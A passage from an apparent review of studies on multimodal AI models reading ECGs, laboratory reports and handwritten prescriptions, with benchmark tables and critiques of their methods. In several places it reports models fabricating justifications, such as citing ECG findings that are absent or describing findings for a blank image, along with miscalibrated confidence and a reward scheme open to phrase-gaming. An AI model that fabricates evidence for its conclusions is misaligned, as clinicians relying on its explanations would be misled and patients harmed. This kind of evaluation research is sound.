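The test was hard for the models in two ways. The images measured only 908 × 1280 pixels, with the leads in two columns, so each lead was at most 640 pixels wide. The prompt also asked only for a label and a confidence score, and gave no examples. Examples seem to help. In an earlier study by Engelstein and colleagues, GPT-4o scored between 53 and 63% on a two-way ECG question without examples and 83% with them. But the images held plenty of information that the general models did not use. The small image networks that Ahammad and colleagues trained on 11,896 tracings from the same hospital scored 0.92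 to 0.94, and 0.85 to 0.86 on PTB-XL, which comes from elsewhere.

Children's ECGs pose an added problem because normal values change with age. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* (Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues, 2026) used scanned tracings from 264 patients at a hospital in Konya, Turkey. Three paediatric cardiologists, each with at least 20 years' experience, agreed on the diagnoses or settled them by vote. The free versions of three models, as available in November 2025, each read every tracing once.

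| Model | Flagged, of 144 abnormal tracings | Flagged, of 120 normal tracings | Flagged, of 22 urgent rhythms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 28 | 13 |
| Copilot | 84 | 58 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 115 | 76 | 22 |

Gemini 3 caught all 22 urgent rhythms, such as a dangerously fast heartbeat or complete AV block, but it flagged 72% of the tracings. Flagging the same share at random would have caught about 16, so the extra six suggest that the model has some ability to recognize urgent rhythms. A doctor would still have to check 191 flagged children to find those 22, which saves little work. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer children but missed 9 of the 22.

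*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, on 13 cardiology tasks built from the records of a Shanghai hospital. The seven models did worst at reading ECGs, where they averaged 17.25 out of 100 and the best scored 20.15. They averaged 86.38 on organising written test reports into a hospital record.

The ECG score combines the share of the cardiologists' key points that an answer covered with a rating of the answer's overall quality, so it isn't the percentage of tracings read correctly. A long answer key could produce low scores for answers that are correct but brief. This happened on several other tasks, including emergency treatment plans, whose quality ratings were about 52 points higher than their key-point scores. For ECGs the two measures were less than 2 points apart, so the answers were also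 poor when judged as a whole.

### Finding a blocked artery

An ECG can help doctors tell whether a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle with blood, is blocked and needs to be reopened quickly. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) compared models and doctors on 36 ECGs from patients sent for emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The angiograms confirmed a blockage in 24 and ruled it out in 12.

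In February 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each read every ECG five times, and the majority answer counted as the model's answer. Five emergency specialists and five residents also read the ECGs, and each group's majority answer counted as the group's answer. Queen of Hearts, a neural network from Powerful Medical that only looks for blocked arteries in ECG images, read them too.

| Reader | Blockages found, of 24 | False alarms, of 12 |
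|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |

ChatGPT 5.2 gave few false alarms but missed many blockages. Gemini 3 Pro did little better than chance, finding 58% of the blockages but also reporting one in half of the patients who had none. Stated confidence was of little use in telling either model's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini's averaged 93% when it was wrong and 94% when it was right, while ChatGPT's averaged 73% and 75%.

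The wording of the question may have lowered the scores of the doctors and general models. It asked whether there was a blockage "causing a STEMI", a heart attack with ST elevation. Many blocked arteries do not raise the ST segment enough to meet the formal criteria, which Akar and colleagues say detect only about 43% of them. A reader who applied those criteria strictly would answer "no" for the rest and be marked wrong. Queen of Hearts received only the image, and its developers had trained it to detect the wider category of blocked arteries. All 36 ECGs came from a set that has been public since 2013, so any of the systems may have been trained on them.

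Consistency across the five runs was again limited, with a kappa of 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro. Kappa among the five specialists was 0.40, but that measures agreement between different people, not the consistency of one person asked five times. Someone who asks a model once may get an answer that differs from the majority answer in the table.

### The same results in 1,000 patients

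Blockages are much rarer among people who come to hospital with chest pain than in this sample, where two-thirds had one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery, and each reader keeps the hit rate and false-alarm rate it had on the 36 ECGs. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, missed 11 of 24 blockages, so it would miss about 23 of the 50 (11/24 × 50). It raised a false alarm on 1 of the 12 ECGs without a blockage, so it would raise about 79 among the other 950 patients (1/12 × 950).

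| Reader | Blockages missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 2 | 317 | 13% |
| Emergency specialists | 17 | 79 | 30% |
| Emergency residents | 19 | 475 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 475 | 6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 23 | 79 | 25% |

Some of these numbers are very uncertain because the sample is small. ChatGPT 5.2's 79 false alarms come from a single wrongly flagged ECG. If it had flagged none wrongly, the figure would have been 0, and if it had flagged two, 158. The study's 95% confidence intervals correspond to 2 to 366 false alarms for ChatGPT 5.2 and 94 to 618 for Queen of Hearts, so the sample can't establish which of them raises fewer.

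The difference in missed blockages is better supported. The same intervals give 13 to 34 misses for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0 to 11 for Queen of Hearts, and the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The false-alarm figures are also probably too high for ordinary patients. Everyone in the sample had seemed ill enough to need emergency angiography, so the 12 without a blockage included many whose ECGs look like a heart attack. A typical patient with chest pain and a healthy heart has a less confusing tracing. Even so, a hospital could hardly send 317 people for an invasive test to find 48 blockages. It could use Queen of Hearts to decide whose ECG a cardiologist should see first. ChatGPT had 23 misses, so it would be unsafe to rely on a reassuring answer from it.

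Speed also matters, because guidelines call for an ECG and a diagnosis within 10 minutes of first medical contact. In Göttingen, ChatGPT-5 took a median of 4.6 minutes to begin its answer, and 14 minutes in one case, while Copilot took 3 seconds.

### Newer models and photographs of paper

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models in Lynch's skin test. The most recent models tested were those in CardioBench, released up to May 2026. Newer models may well read ECGs better, but the existing results are only weak evidence for predicting by how much. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score in CardioBench, but only 0.06 points separated the top two models on ECGs, so doing well on other medical tasks did not lead to a clear advantage on ECGs.

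The studies also provide little evidence on how accurately models read a phone photograph of a paper printout, which is what a patient would send. Soubh and colleagues made their images directly from digital recordings, as did Ahammad and colleagues. Saraç and colleagues used paper ECGs, but scanned them on an office scanner at a fixed resolution and left out recordings with serious artefacts.

Research on other ECG software suggests that photographs will make the task harder. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) describes a program that converts pictures of paper ECGs back into voltages. It recovered the signal less cleanly from phone photographs, because the paper is often not flat, the lighting is uneven and the phone moves. In *Robust Transfer Learning for Paper ECG Recognition*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised network on ECG images that they had degraded in steps,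 and it performed better than rival networks when the damage was severe. A general model has no such training unless its developer provides it, and a crease or shadow across the ST segment can easily be larger than the 1 mm of elevation a reader is looking for.

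## Where ECG reading breaks down, step by step

Accuracy scores for whole tracings show that general models read ECGs poorly, but not where the reading goes wrong. Oh and colleagues, most of them at KAIST, a South Korean university, built ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark to find out. It has more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses, including AV block, heart attack and extra beats, but not atrial fibrillation or a long QT interval. For each case, a model answers about 11 questions, each testing one step toward the diagnosis.

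### An answer key computed from the signal

Public ECG collections usually record the diagnosis but not the measurements behind it, so researchers can't use them to check whether a model measured an interval correctly. Oh and colleagues wrote a program that computes these measurements from the raw voltages in PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, a collection from a US hospital.

A neural network first marks where each P wave, QRS complex and T wave begins and ends in every lead. The program then cleans up the result with fixed rules, such as accepting a wave only if it appears at the same moment in at least 4 of the 12 leads. It calculates the intervals, heights and axis from these boundaries and turns them into findings, such as "prolonged PR interval" when the PR interval is over 200 ms in most beats. Decision diagrams then combine the findings into a diagnosis. The team drew up the diagrams from published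 guidelines, and three specialists in internal medicine checked them.

The team kept a recording only if the program's diagnosis matched the label in the original collection. The specialists also checked 143 sample cases, and the researchers reviewed the rest.

On a separate public dataset, the program found essentially every QRS complex and about 98% of P waves. A boundary counted as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's mark, which is a standard tolerance for this kind of test but almost twice the width of the normal PR range. The result therefore shows that the program finds the waves, but gives little information about how precisely it measures them. Better evidence comes from two physicians who answered the benchmark's questions from the ECG images. They chose the same range for a measurement as the program 93 to 100% of the time.

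### Complete left bundle branch block, question by question

The wiring that carries each heartbeat into the lower chambers splits into a left and a right branch. In complete left bundle branch block, the left branch doesn't conduct, so the signal reaches the lower left chamber late, through slower heart muscle. This widens the QRS complex and changes its shape. Doctors describe the shape by labelling an upward peak R, a dip before it Q and a dip after it S.

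The researchers first ask the model whether the tracing suggests this diagnosis. Whatever the output, they then ask about the findings that the diagnosis requires, starting with the width of the QRS complex.

| Step | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the criterion | Which criterion matters for this diagnosis? | A wide QRS complex, among criteria that don't apply |
| Identify the finding | Is the QRS complex wide on this ECG? | Yes or no |
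| Locate the wave | Which stretch of the recording shows it? | A QRS complex, a P wave, a T wave or a stretch outside the QRS complex |
| Measure it | How long does it last? | Five ranges, from 120–130 ms to above 160 ms |
| Decide | Does the ECG suggest the diagnosis? | Yes, no or "further findings are required" |

The grounding step consists of locating and measuring. When a finding appears only in certain leads, the model must also pick those leads out of five. The wrong options are hard to rule out using general knowledge. Some of the wrong criteria describe features that are present in the tracing but irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the wrong leads don't show the finding in that patient.

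Other conditions also widen the QRS complex, so the right decision after the first finding is that more are needed. The next three are dominant S waves in leads V1 and V2, an upright QRS complex with a single peak and no Q wave in the lateral leads (which view the heart from the left), and a notch in the R wave in those same leads.

Oh and colleagues use this diagnosis to explain their depth score, which runs from 0 to 4 for each finding. Each step is worth one point, and the grounding step splits its point among its parts. After a mistake, the researchers give the model the correct answers for that finding and move on to the next finding. An imaginary model might score as follows.

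| Finding | What the model gets right | Where it stops | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | Criterion, presence, place in the recording | Wrong length | 2.5 |
| Dominant S waves in V1 and V2 | Everything | – | 4 |
| Upright QRS without Q waves, lateral leads | Criterion | Says the finding is absent | 1 |
| Notched R waves, lateral leads | Criterion, presence | Wrong leads | 2 |

The average over the four findings is 2.375, and the whole chain has 19 questions.

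The team reports four other scores. First-diagnosis accuracy is accuracy on the opening yes-or-no question. Strict completion requires every later answer to be right, while lenient completion does not penalize a model for settling on a diagnosis when it should have asked for further findings. Guided accuracy is how often the model gets the last decision right when given the correct answers to all the earlier steps.

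### The right criterion and the wrong measurement

General models got between about 50% (chance) and 68% (GPT-5.2) of first diagnoses right. No model of any kind completed more than about 7% of chains under the strict rule, or about 11% under the lenient one. Random guessing completes 0.24%. Average depth was above 1 for all but the smallest models and rarely passed 2, so models usually chose the right criterion and then failed to detect or locate the finding.

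The two physicians' results show how much of this comes from the difficulty of the test. One was a general practitioner and the other was board-certified in internal medicine. They worked through 147 cases, one for each route through the decision diagrams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 73 cases from PTB-XL. GEM and ECG-R1 are language models trained specially for ECGs.

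| Question | Gemini-3-Flash | ECG-R1 | GEM | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 67.1 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Choose the criterion | 96.2 | 85.2 | 60.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Identify the finding | 61.0 | 73.1 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Find the leads | 68.3 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Locate the wave | 53.3 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Measure it | 36.4 | 29.9 | 26.2 | 95.3 | 100 |
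| Decide | 67.0 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |
| Whole chain, strict | 6.8 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 56.2 | 71.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash nearly always identified what to look for. It was much worse at detecting whether the finding was present, where random guessing would score 50%, and worst at measuring, where guessing among five ranges would score 20%. Its measurement score was higher on the MIMIC-IV-ECG cases, at 54.6%, but the physicians scored 93% and 97%.

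The measurement questions are demanding because the QRS ranges are 10 ms wide, which is 1.5 pixels on the 1,500-pixel strip in the earlier worked example. But the physicians answered from the same images, so the detail was visible. When Oh and colleagues removed the options for time segments and measurements and let models give their own answers, Gemini-3-Flash completed 6.3% of all the PTB-XL chains, about as many as before, so the failures don't come from the multiple-choice format either.

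Gemini-3-Flash also tended to settle on a diagnosis too early. The published percentages imply that the 73 cases contained 182 findings, each requiring a decision. Gemini-3-Flash got 69 of the 73 final decisions right, but only about 53 of the 109 earlier ones, where the correct answer was always that further findings were required. The physicians rarely made this mistake. But ignoring it raised the number of chains Gemini-3-Flash completed only from 5 to 6.

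### What models can do with correct findings

Models diagnosed well when the researchers gave them the correct ECG findings, which suggests that poor reading is the main problem. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67.67% to 85.73%. On PTB-XL, Gemini-3-Flash rose from 64% to 92%, and the medical model Hulu-Med rose from 57%, barely better than chance, to 99%.

On the physicians' 73 cases, Gemini-3-Flash had a guided accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 72.6% for the general practitioner and 89.0% for the specialist. It was better than both doctors at drawing the textbook conclusion from the findings, but far worse at identifying those findings on the tracing.

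Gemini-3-Flash completed 8% of chains under the lenient rule. By a rough calculation, it would have completed about 86% if it had read every tracing perfectly and kept its own accuracy on criteria and final decisions (0.962^2.5 × 0.945, since a case has about 2.5 findings on average).

Guided accuracy probably overstates medical knowledge somewhat, because by the final decision the model has a transcript that leads step by step to the answer. In many chains, a model that knew no cardiology could do well by answering "yes" if the last finding was present and "no" if it was absent. The scores for choosing the criterion are better evidence of knowledge, because at that step the model must pick the relevant finding itself.

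### Removing or swapping the ECG

Oh and colleagues also repeated the test with no ECG and with an ECG from a patient with a different diagnosis. The table shows first-diagnosis accuracy on PTB-XL.

| Model | Correct ECG | No ECG | Another patient's ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64% | 55% | 56% |
| GEM | 84% | 55% | 55% |
| ECG-R1 | 86% | 50% | 54% |

All three models' accuracy fell to roughly chance, so their first diagnoses did depend on the tracing. The correct ECG raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

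Progress through the steps changed much less. Without the right ECG, the models kept 72 to 91% of their depth scores. The team concludes that models use the ECG to form a general impression but make little use of it when they have to locate or measure something.

The depth result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model can earn much of the score without an ECG. A model that always chose the right criterion and guessed everything else would reach a depth of about 1.6: one point for the criterion, half a point for guessing whether the finding is present, and about 0.1 for lucky guesses after that. A model with good medical knowledge was therefore bound to keep most of its score without the correct ECG. The more worrying result is that models with the correct ECG scored little higher than 1.6.

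Completing a chain depends less on knowledge alone. ECG-R1 completed 6.42% of PTB-XL chains with the correct ECG, 3.44% with another patient's and 0.39% with none. Gemini-3-Flash completed 5.35% with another patient's ECG and at most about 7% with the correct one. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports that one model correctly described a placeholder image as blank, then invented findings for it when questioned.

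### Checking free explanations against the signal

In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) separated reading from knowledge in another way. They let each model explain its diagnosis freely, then checked the explanation twice.

The researchers checked perception with a program built on Claude Opus 4.5, which split each explanation into separate claims, such as ST elevation in V1, and wrote code to test each claim against the raw signal. To check the medical reasoning, which they call deduction, they deleted the name of the diagnosis from the explanation and searched a database of published criteria for the passages closest to the remaining text. An explanation scored well if those passages described the patient's true diagnosis.

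The perception checker is good but imperfect. On cardiologists' own notes, it confirmed 83% of individual claims, and every claim in 67% of the notes. When the researchers reversed the notes, for example by changing "wide" to "narrow", 12% still passed. A model's score is therefore more fairly compared with 67% than with 100%.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from a plotted ECG, every claim held up in only about 15 to 16% of its explanations. Most of the other results were below 10%, although two specialised models that read the signal directly reached 25 to 30% on some tasks. At least half of the claims held up in 70 to 80% of explanations.

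In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep QS complexes, which are QRS complexes that point entirely downward. These are a sign of a heart attack, but this patient's ECG had none. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model reached the diagnosis first and then made up a justification for it. A doctor who trusted the diagnosis because of the explanation would be relying on a finding that isn't on the ECG.

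Across models and tasks, final accuracy correlated strongly with the deduction score (r = 0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but barely with the perception score (r = 0.18). The strong correlation is partly a result of the scoring method. An explanation earns deduction marks by matching the criteria for the true diagnosis, so a model with the wrong diagnosis nearly always loses them. The weak correlation with perception is more informative, because the scoring method doesn't prevent models that describe the tracing accurately from also being right more often.

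Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned better from a plotted ECG than from the raw voltages, perhaps because general models are trained on few raw signals.

### PULSE, GEM and ECG-R1

In the KAIST test, models trained specifically on ECGs were much better at naming the diagnosis, but their grounding was still poor.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, trained PULSE on more than a million question-and-answer pairs about ECG images. Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, added the ECG signal itself as a second input, along with 30,000 detailed explanations. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, also used both inputs, and finished training with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for citing the right evidence as well as for making the right diagnosis.

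On the 73 PTB-XL cases, ECG-R1 got 62 first diagnoses right, one fewer than each physician. It was better than Gemini-3-Flash at identifying whether a finding was present. But it chose the right stretch of the recording 25.7% of the time and the right measurement 29.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 25% and 20%. GEM did no better. A doctor might therefore get the correct diagnosis from ECG-R1 and an interval that is close to a guess.

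This contrasts sharply with the grounding score of 80.57 out of 100 that Jin and colleagues report for ECG-R1. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, grade the explanations against a rubric. Oh and colleagues object that such a judge isn't given the tracing, so it can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether the ECG supports it. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. GEM's grounding score was about 75 with GPT-4o as the judge and 65 with DeepSeek-V3.1, on test sets of the same 2,381 recordings.

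These models' training may explain the gap. All three trained on explanations that language models wrote. According to Oh and colleagues, the language model that wrote PULSE's examples had no direct access to the signals. For GEM and ECG-R1, the language model received measurements that a program had extracted, which is an improvement. For ECG-R1, it also had to follow a textbook procedure for reading an ECG.

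ECG-R1's reward for evidence counts how many expected phrases appear in each step of its answer. These phrases are often similar for patients with the same diagnosis, so a model that recognises the overall pattern can earn much of the reward by writing the phrases that usually accompany that pattern. DermoGPT's reward for skin features has a similar weakness.

Some evidence favours ECG-R1. Four cardiologists rated its explanations of 100 cases 4.34 out of 5 for freedom from medical errors, compared with 2.83 for GPT-5.1. The KAIST test may also have disadvantaged GEM and ECG-R1 by giving them only an image of the ECG. Both can also take the signal, which records timing exactly. Jin and colleagues found that removing either the image or the signal lowered GEM's scores substantially and ECG-R1's by less. Neither paper shows how well these models would answer the measurement questions with the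 signal included.

The high first-diagnosis scores may also overstate these models' ability, since ECG-R1's training data came from the same two collections as the test. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) addresses the grounding problem with training data that follow the steps cardiologists take to locate and measure waves, and it reports more accurate measurements as a result.

### Clear cases, a fixed order and an unfamiliar answer

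Oh and colleagues limited the benchmark to clear-cut cases, leaving out noisy recordings, patients with several overlapping conditions and measurements close to a threshold, such as a PR interval of 205 ms. They describe it as a test of the minimum a model should be able to do. The images are clean plots drawn by software, not photographs of printouts.

The test is also harder than clinical practice because it requires every finding in the textbook order. An experienced doctor who is certain after two findings won't necessarily check the other two. Even the specialist failed to complete 21 of the 73 PTB-XL chains. The low completion rates therefore exaggerate how often a model would be wrong in practice, and its accuracy on each type of question is a better guide to what it can read.

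The answer format hurt the specialised models most. ECG-R1's accuracy fell from 86% on the first diagnosis to 23% when it had all the correct findings. This drop makes no sense as a measure of knowledge, because the model kept choosing "further findings are required" even when none were left. When the researchers allowed only "yes" or "no", its accuracy with nearly all the findings supplied was about 90%, though it still gave the disallowed answer in up to 18% of replies at one stage of the test. ECG-R1 seems to have learned a narrow style of question and answer, which would matter in conversation because patients and doctors phrase things in many ways.

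The evaluation has smaller weaknesses. Gemini-3-Flash graded every answer against the key, including its own, although multiple-choice questions leave little room for bias. Each model took the test once, and the comparison group was only two physicians, neither of them a cardiologist. None of these weaknesses could plausibly explain the gap between 36% and 95% on measurement.

The models' age matters more. The newest general models in the test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, date from December 2025. The code and data are public, so developers can test newer models on the same questions.

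## Reading laboratory reports, notes and other clinical documents

Documents are on average the easiest of the three kinds of image, because the model only has to copy a printed value, such as a potassium result, rather than measure one, such as the PR interval on an ECG. But a single report can hold dozens of numbers, and the usual accuracy scores hardly change when one of them is wrong.

### Two routes from page to answer

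The older method uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds the text in an image and converts it to characters. A language model then works from those characters, without the page image. In the newer method, a multimodal model takes in the page as image tokens and writes the answer directly.

The OCR route often fails on layout, because OCR usually turns a table into a stream of text. If the software skips a row or joins the wrong columns, the language model has no image to check the text against. Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) warn in *MedRepBench* that such mistakes carry through to the answer, so a normal result may be reported as abnormal.

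Even a low rate of text recognition errors can make data extraction much less accurate. *Key Coverage Matters* (2026) tested this by corrupting about 2.5% of the characters in 1,242 clinical reports. A program that extracts fields from the text fell from 0.91 to 0.63 on F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrong fields. With 5% corrupted, it fell to 0.48. The program was much simpler than a current language model, which could repair some of the spelling, but no model can reliably repair a wrong digit.

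OCR followed by a language model can fail almost completely on handwriting. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested this method on 27 photographs of handwritten prescriptions with 45 drug entries. With the tiny language model Gemma 3 270M, it recovered one of the 45. With Qwen3-0.6B, which is about twice the size, it recovered three but also produced six unsafe outputs.

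A model that reads the page directly keeps the layout but makes other mistakes. Shang and colleagues inspected these mistakes by hand and found wrong characters in small print, values matched to the wrong place in complicated tables, and missed flags for abnormal results.

Direct readers also use context to fill in what they can't make out. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, count this as a strength, and it does help with a half-legible word such as "hypertension". It helps much less with numbers, because the rest of the page rarely shows whether a digit is a 3 or an 8.

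### Phone photographs of printed reports

Researchers usually score a transcription with two rates. The character error rate is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the text, divided by the number of characters in the correct version. The word error rate is the same calculation with words. If a model reads "Potassium 4.1 mmol/L" as "Potassium 4.7 mmol/L", the character error rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, and the word error rate is 1 in 3.

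*Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2025) compared how well five OCR systems and three multimodal models transcribed 60 printed ultrasound reports that clinicians in India had photographed with their phones. The multimodal models were small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. The table shows six of the eight.

| System | Type | Character error rate | Word error rate | Numbers copied exactly |
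|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | OCR | 18.9% | 27.6% | 75.6% |
| PaddleOCR | OCR | 11.1% | 18.3% | 67.4% |
| docTR | OCR | 10.8% | 17.3% | 88.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | Multimodal | 4.0% | 9.6% | 92.7% |
| Phi-4 MM | Multimodal | 3.5% | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 VL | Multimodal | 3.1% | 7.8% | 95.0% |

The multimodal models clearly performed best. The last column matters most for patients, and the error rates are a poor guide to it. PaddleOCR made fewer character errors than Tesseract but copied fewer numbers correctly. The team also removed all punctuation before calculating the error rates, so 4.1 and 41 counted as the same text and a lost decimal point could affect only the last column.

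Blur and shadows raised Tesseract's error rate, and tilted pages raised docTR's. The multimodal models were largely unaffected, but most of the photographs were only mildly degraded, so the test provides little evidence about severe glare or folds. When another document was visible in the background, the multimodal models sometimes transcribed that too, which could put another patient's result into the answer.

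### MedRepBench

Shang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu collected 1,925 images of Chinese medical reports from an online medical service, including phone photographs, screenshots and electronic documents. For each test on a laboratory report, a model had to extract the name, value, unit and reference range, and say whether the result was abnormal. The score is recall, the share of the correct entries that the model reproduced.

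The team ran models on the image alone, then on the image plus text from optical character recognition (OCR). They also gave the OCR text to language models that can't see images, to estimate the best possible score when OCR is nearly perfect.

| Field | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, image only | LLaMA-4-Maverick, image only | LLaMA-4-Maverick, image and text | DeepSeek-V3, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test name | 90.1% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
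| Value | 76.3% | 72.3% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Unit | 79.3% | 78.8% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Reference range | 81.6% | 77.6% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Abnormal or not | 59.7% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

The two models read names well directly from the image but read values much less accurately. Qwen2.5-VL-32B read values and ranges better than the other model but was worse at judging whether a result was abnormal, so some of its errors came from comparing values with ranges rather than from reading them.

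The text-only scores are a less reliable upper bound than they seem. Shang and colleagues created the answer key by running OCR on the reports and having a language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the text into fields. People audited 200 reports and agreed with over 97% of the fields. If the tested models received text from the same OCR system, they would have gained marks for repeating the OCR mistakes left in the key, while a model that read the page correctly would have lost marks.

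The image-only scores may also overstate the models' accuracy in practice, because the team removed low-resolution images, badly blurred ones and cut-off pages, all of which patients send.

The models also wrote explanations for patients from the image alone. DeepSeek-R1 graded them, and its grades matched those of human reviewers in 88% of 60 sample cases. Even for the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it found severe factual errors or unsupported medical claims in about a third of the explanations.

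These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and Shang and colleagues left out GPT, Gemini and Claude. Small models have improved since. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, scored 78% on extracting laboratory results, up from 60% for its predecessor, according to Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. Google used an internal test, so these scores aren't comparable with those from Shang and colleagues.

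### Citrus-V's test from patients' uploads

*Citrus-V* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, MedDocBench. The team started with about two million images that Chinese patients had uploaded during online consultations. Two models converted each laboratory report into a table, and the team kept only the reports on which the models agreed. MedDocBench contains only the hard cases, defined as those where the models agreed only after software had rotated and flattened the page. It therefore leaves out pages so damaged that the models never agreed. The paper gives the test's size as 500 items, but its breakdown by task adds up to 600.

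| Model | Extract the whole laboratory report | Read one field | Compare results with ranges | Average, including other documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 71 | 37 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 79 | 57 | 70 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 80 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71 | 83 | 31 | 66 |
| Lingshu-32B | 63 | 73 | 32 | 59 |
| Citrus-V 33B | 90 | 96 | 88 | 88 |

Scores are out of 100. Every model except Citrus-V did much worse at comparing results with their reference ranges than at reading one field. To make the comparison, a model must read at least two entries in the same row correctly and then judge them correctly.

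Lingshu, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-VL, read documents worse than Qwen2.5-VL itself. Ru and colleagues saw something similar with skin diseases, where training a model to name them made it worse at describing them.

Citrus-V's lead is probably inflated, because its training data included more than 380,000 laboratory-report questions from the same labelling process as the test. It had therefore learned the expected format and the tendencies of the models that generated the answers. The documents are also in Chinese, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason Doubao beat the GPT models.

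A model can make row errors less likely by enlarging one row at a time. In an example from *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a model zooms in on one line of a warped report, reads a value of 26.2 against a range of 27 to 34, and correctly answers that the result is low.

### Handwriting

On clean printouts from a single type of machine, extraction can be nearly perfect. *Coherent Interpretation of Entire Visual Field Test Reports* (Tan, 2025) found that ChatGPT-4o copied the summary measurements from 60 eye-test reports without an error. In *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?* (2026), a model with an ordinary prompt also extracted every value correctly, but forcing it to follow a fixed output format produced some wrong numbers and lowered accuracy to 97% on one type of report.

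Handwriting is much harder. Pather and colleagues tested models on 49 handwritten maternity records from South Africa. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored 85%, but this included credit for leaving the forms' many empty boxes blank. On the boxes staff had filled in, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% and GPT-5.4 scored 76%. In the section for test results, where staff had squeezed dates and notes into the margins, no model scored above 56%. GPT-5.4 wrote something in 6% of the empty boxes, the lowest rate of any model.

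In *RxScribe Bench*, a larger test from September 2026, Somil, Saini and colleagues ran four leading models three times on each of 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. In this table, an invented medication entry is either a drug that isn't on the page or a wrong active ingredient for one that is.

| Model | Score on the list of medicines | Score on the rest of the page | Blank fields filled in | Invented medication entries per reading |
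|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 78% | 7% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 79% | 17% | 0.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49% | 79% | 9% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 76% | 21% | 0.9 |

The medicine list matters most but had the lowest scores, partly because near misses there earned no credit, while near misses elsewhere earned partial credit.

The model invented roughly one medication entry per prescription. Most of these entries were wrong active ingredients. Prescriptions rarely state the active ingredient, so the model had to supply it from the brand name. These errors came from gaps in the model's knowledge rather than from misreading the prescription, but a pharmacist who relied on them could still make a harmful mistake.

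Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in the most blank fields and also attempted the most badly written ones. All four models left about a fifth to a quarter of the badly written fields empty, though human annotators could read them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were not tested.

These tests also score one image at a time, which is simpler than a real consultation. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 417 real Chinese online consultations with 2,108 attachments, about five each. When a model is given several reports, it can copy a potassium result correctly and still give a wrong answer because the result is from last year's test.

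### Which errors are dangerous

Average scores treat most errors alike. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this for general documents such as financial tables and government forms. They call an error critical if it can mislead a reader, major if it leaves a visible gap and minor if the meaning survives. One critical error lowers a page's score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. On this scale, the best specialised document reader scored 90.1 and the best general vision model 85.7. LlamaIndex, the company behind the test, sells document-reading software, so it has an interest in that comparison.

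The distinction between misleading errors and visible gaps also works well for medical documents. The table below lists the most dangerous errors first, based on how much harm they can do and how hard they are to spot. This order is a judgement and would change with the document.

| Error | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | Potassium of 6.4 read as 4.4 | Only the page, or a printed flag that no longer fits |
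| Value from the next row | One liver enzyme gets the result of another | Only the page, if the two tests have similar ranges |
| Invented entry | A drug appears in a blank field | The patient, who may know they don't take it |
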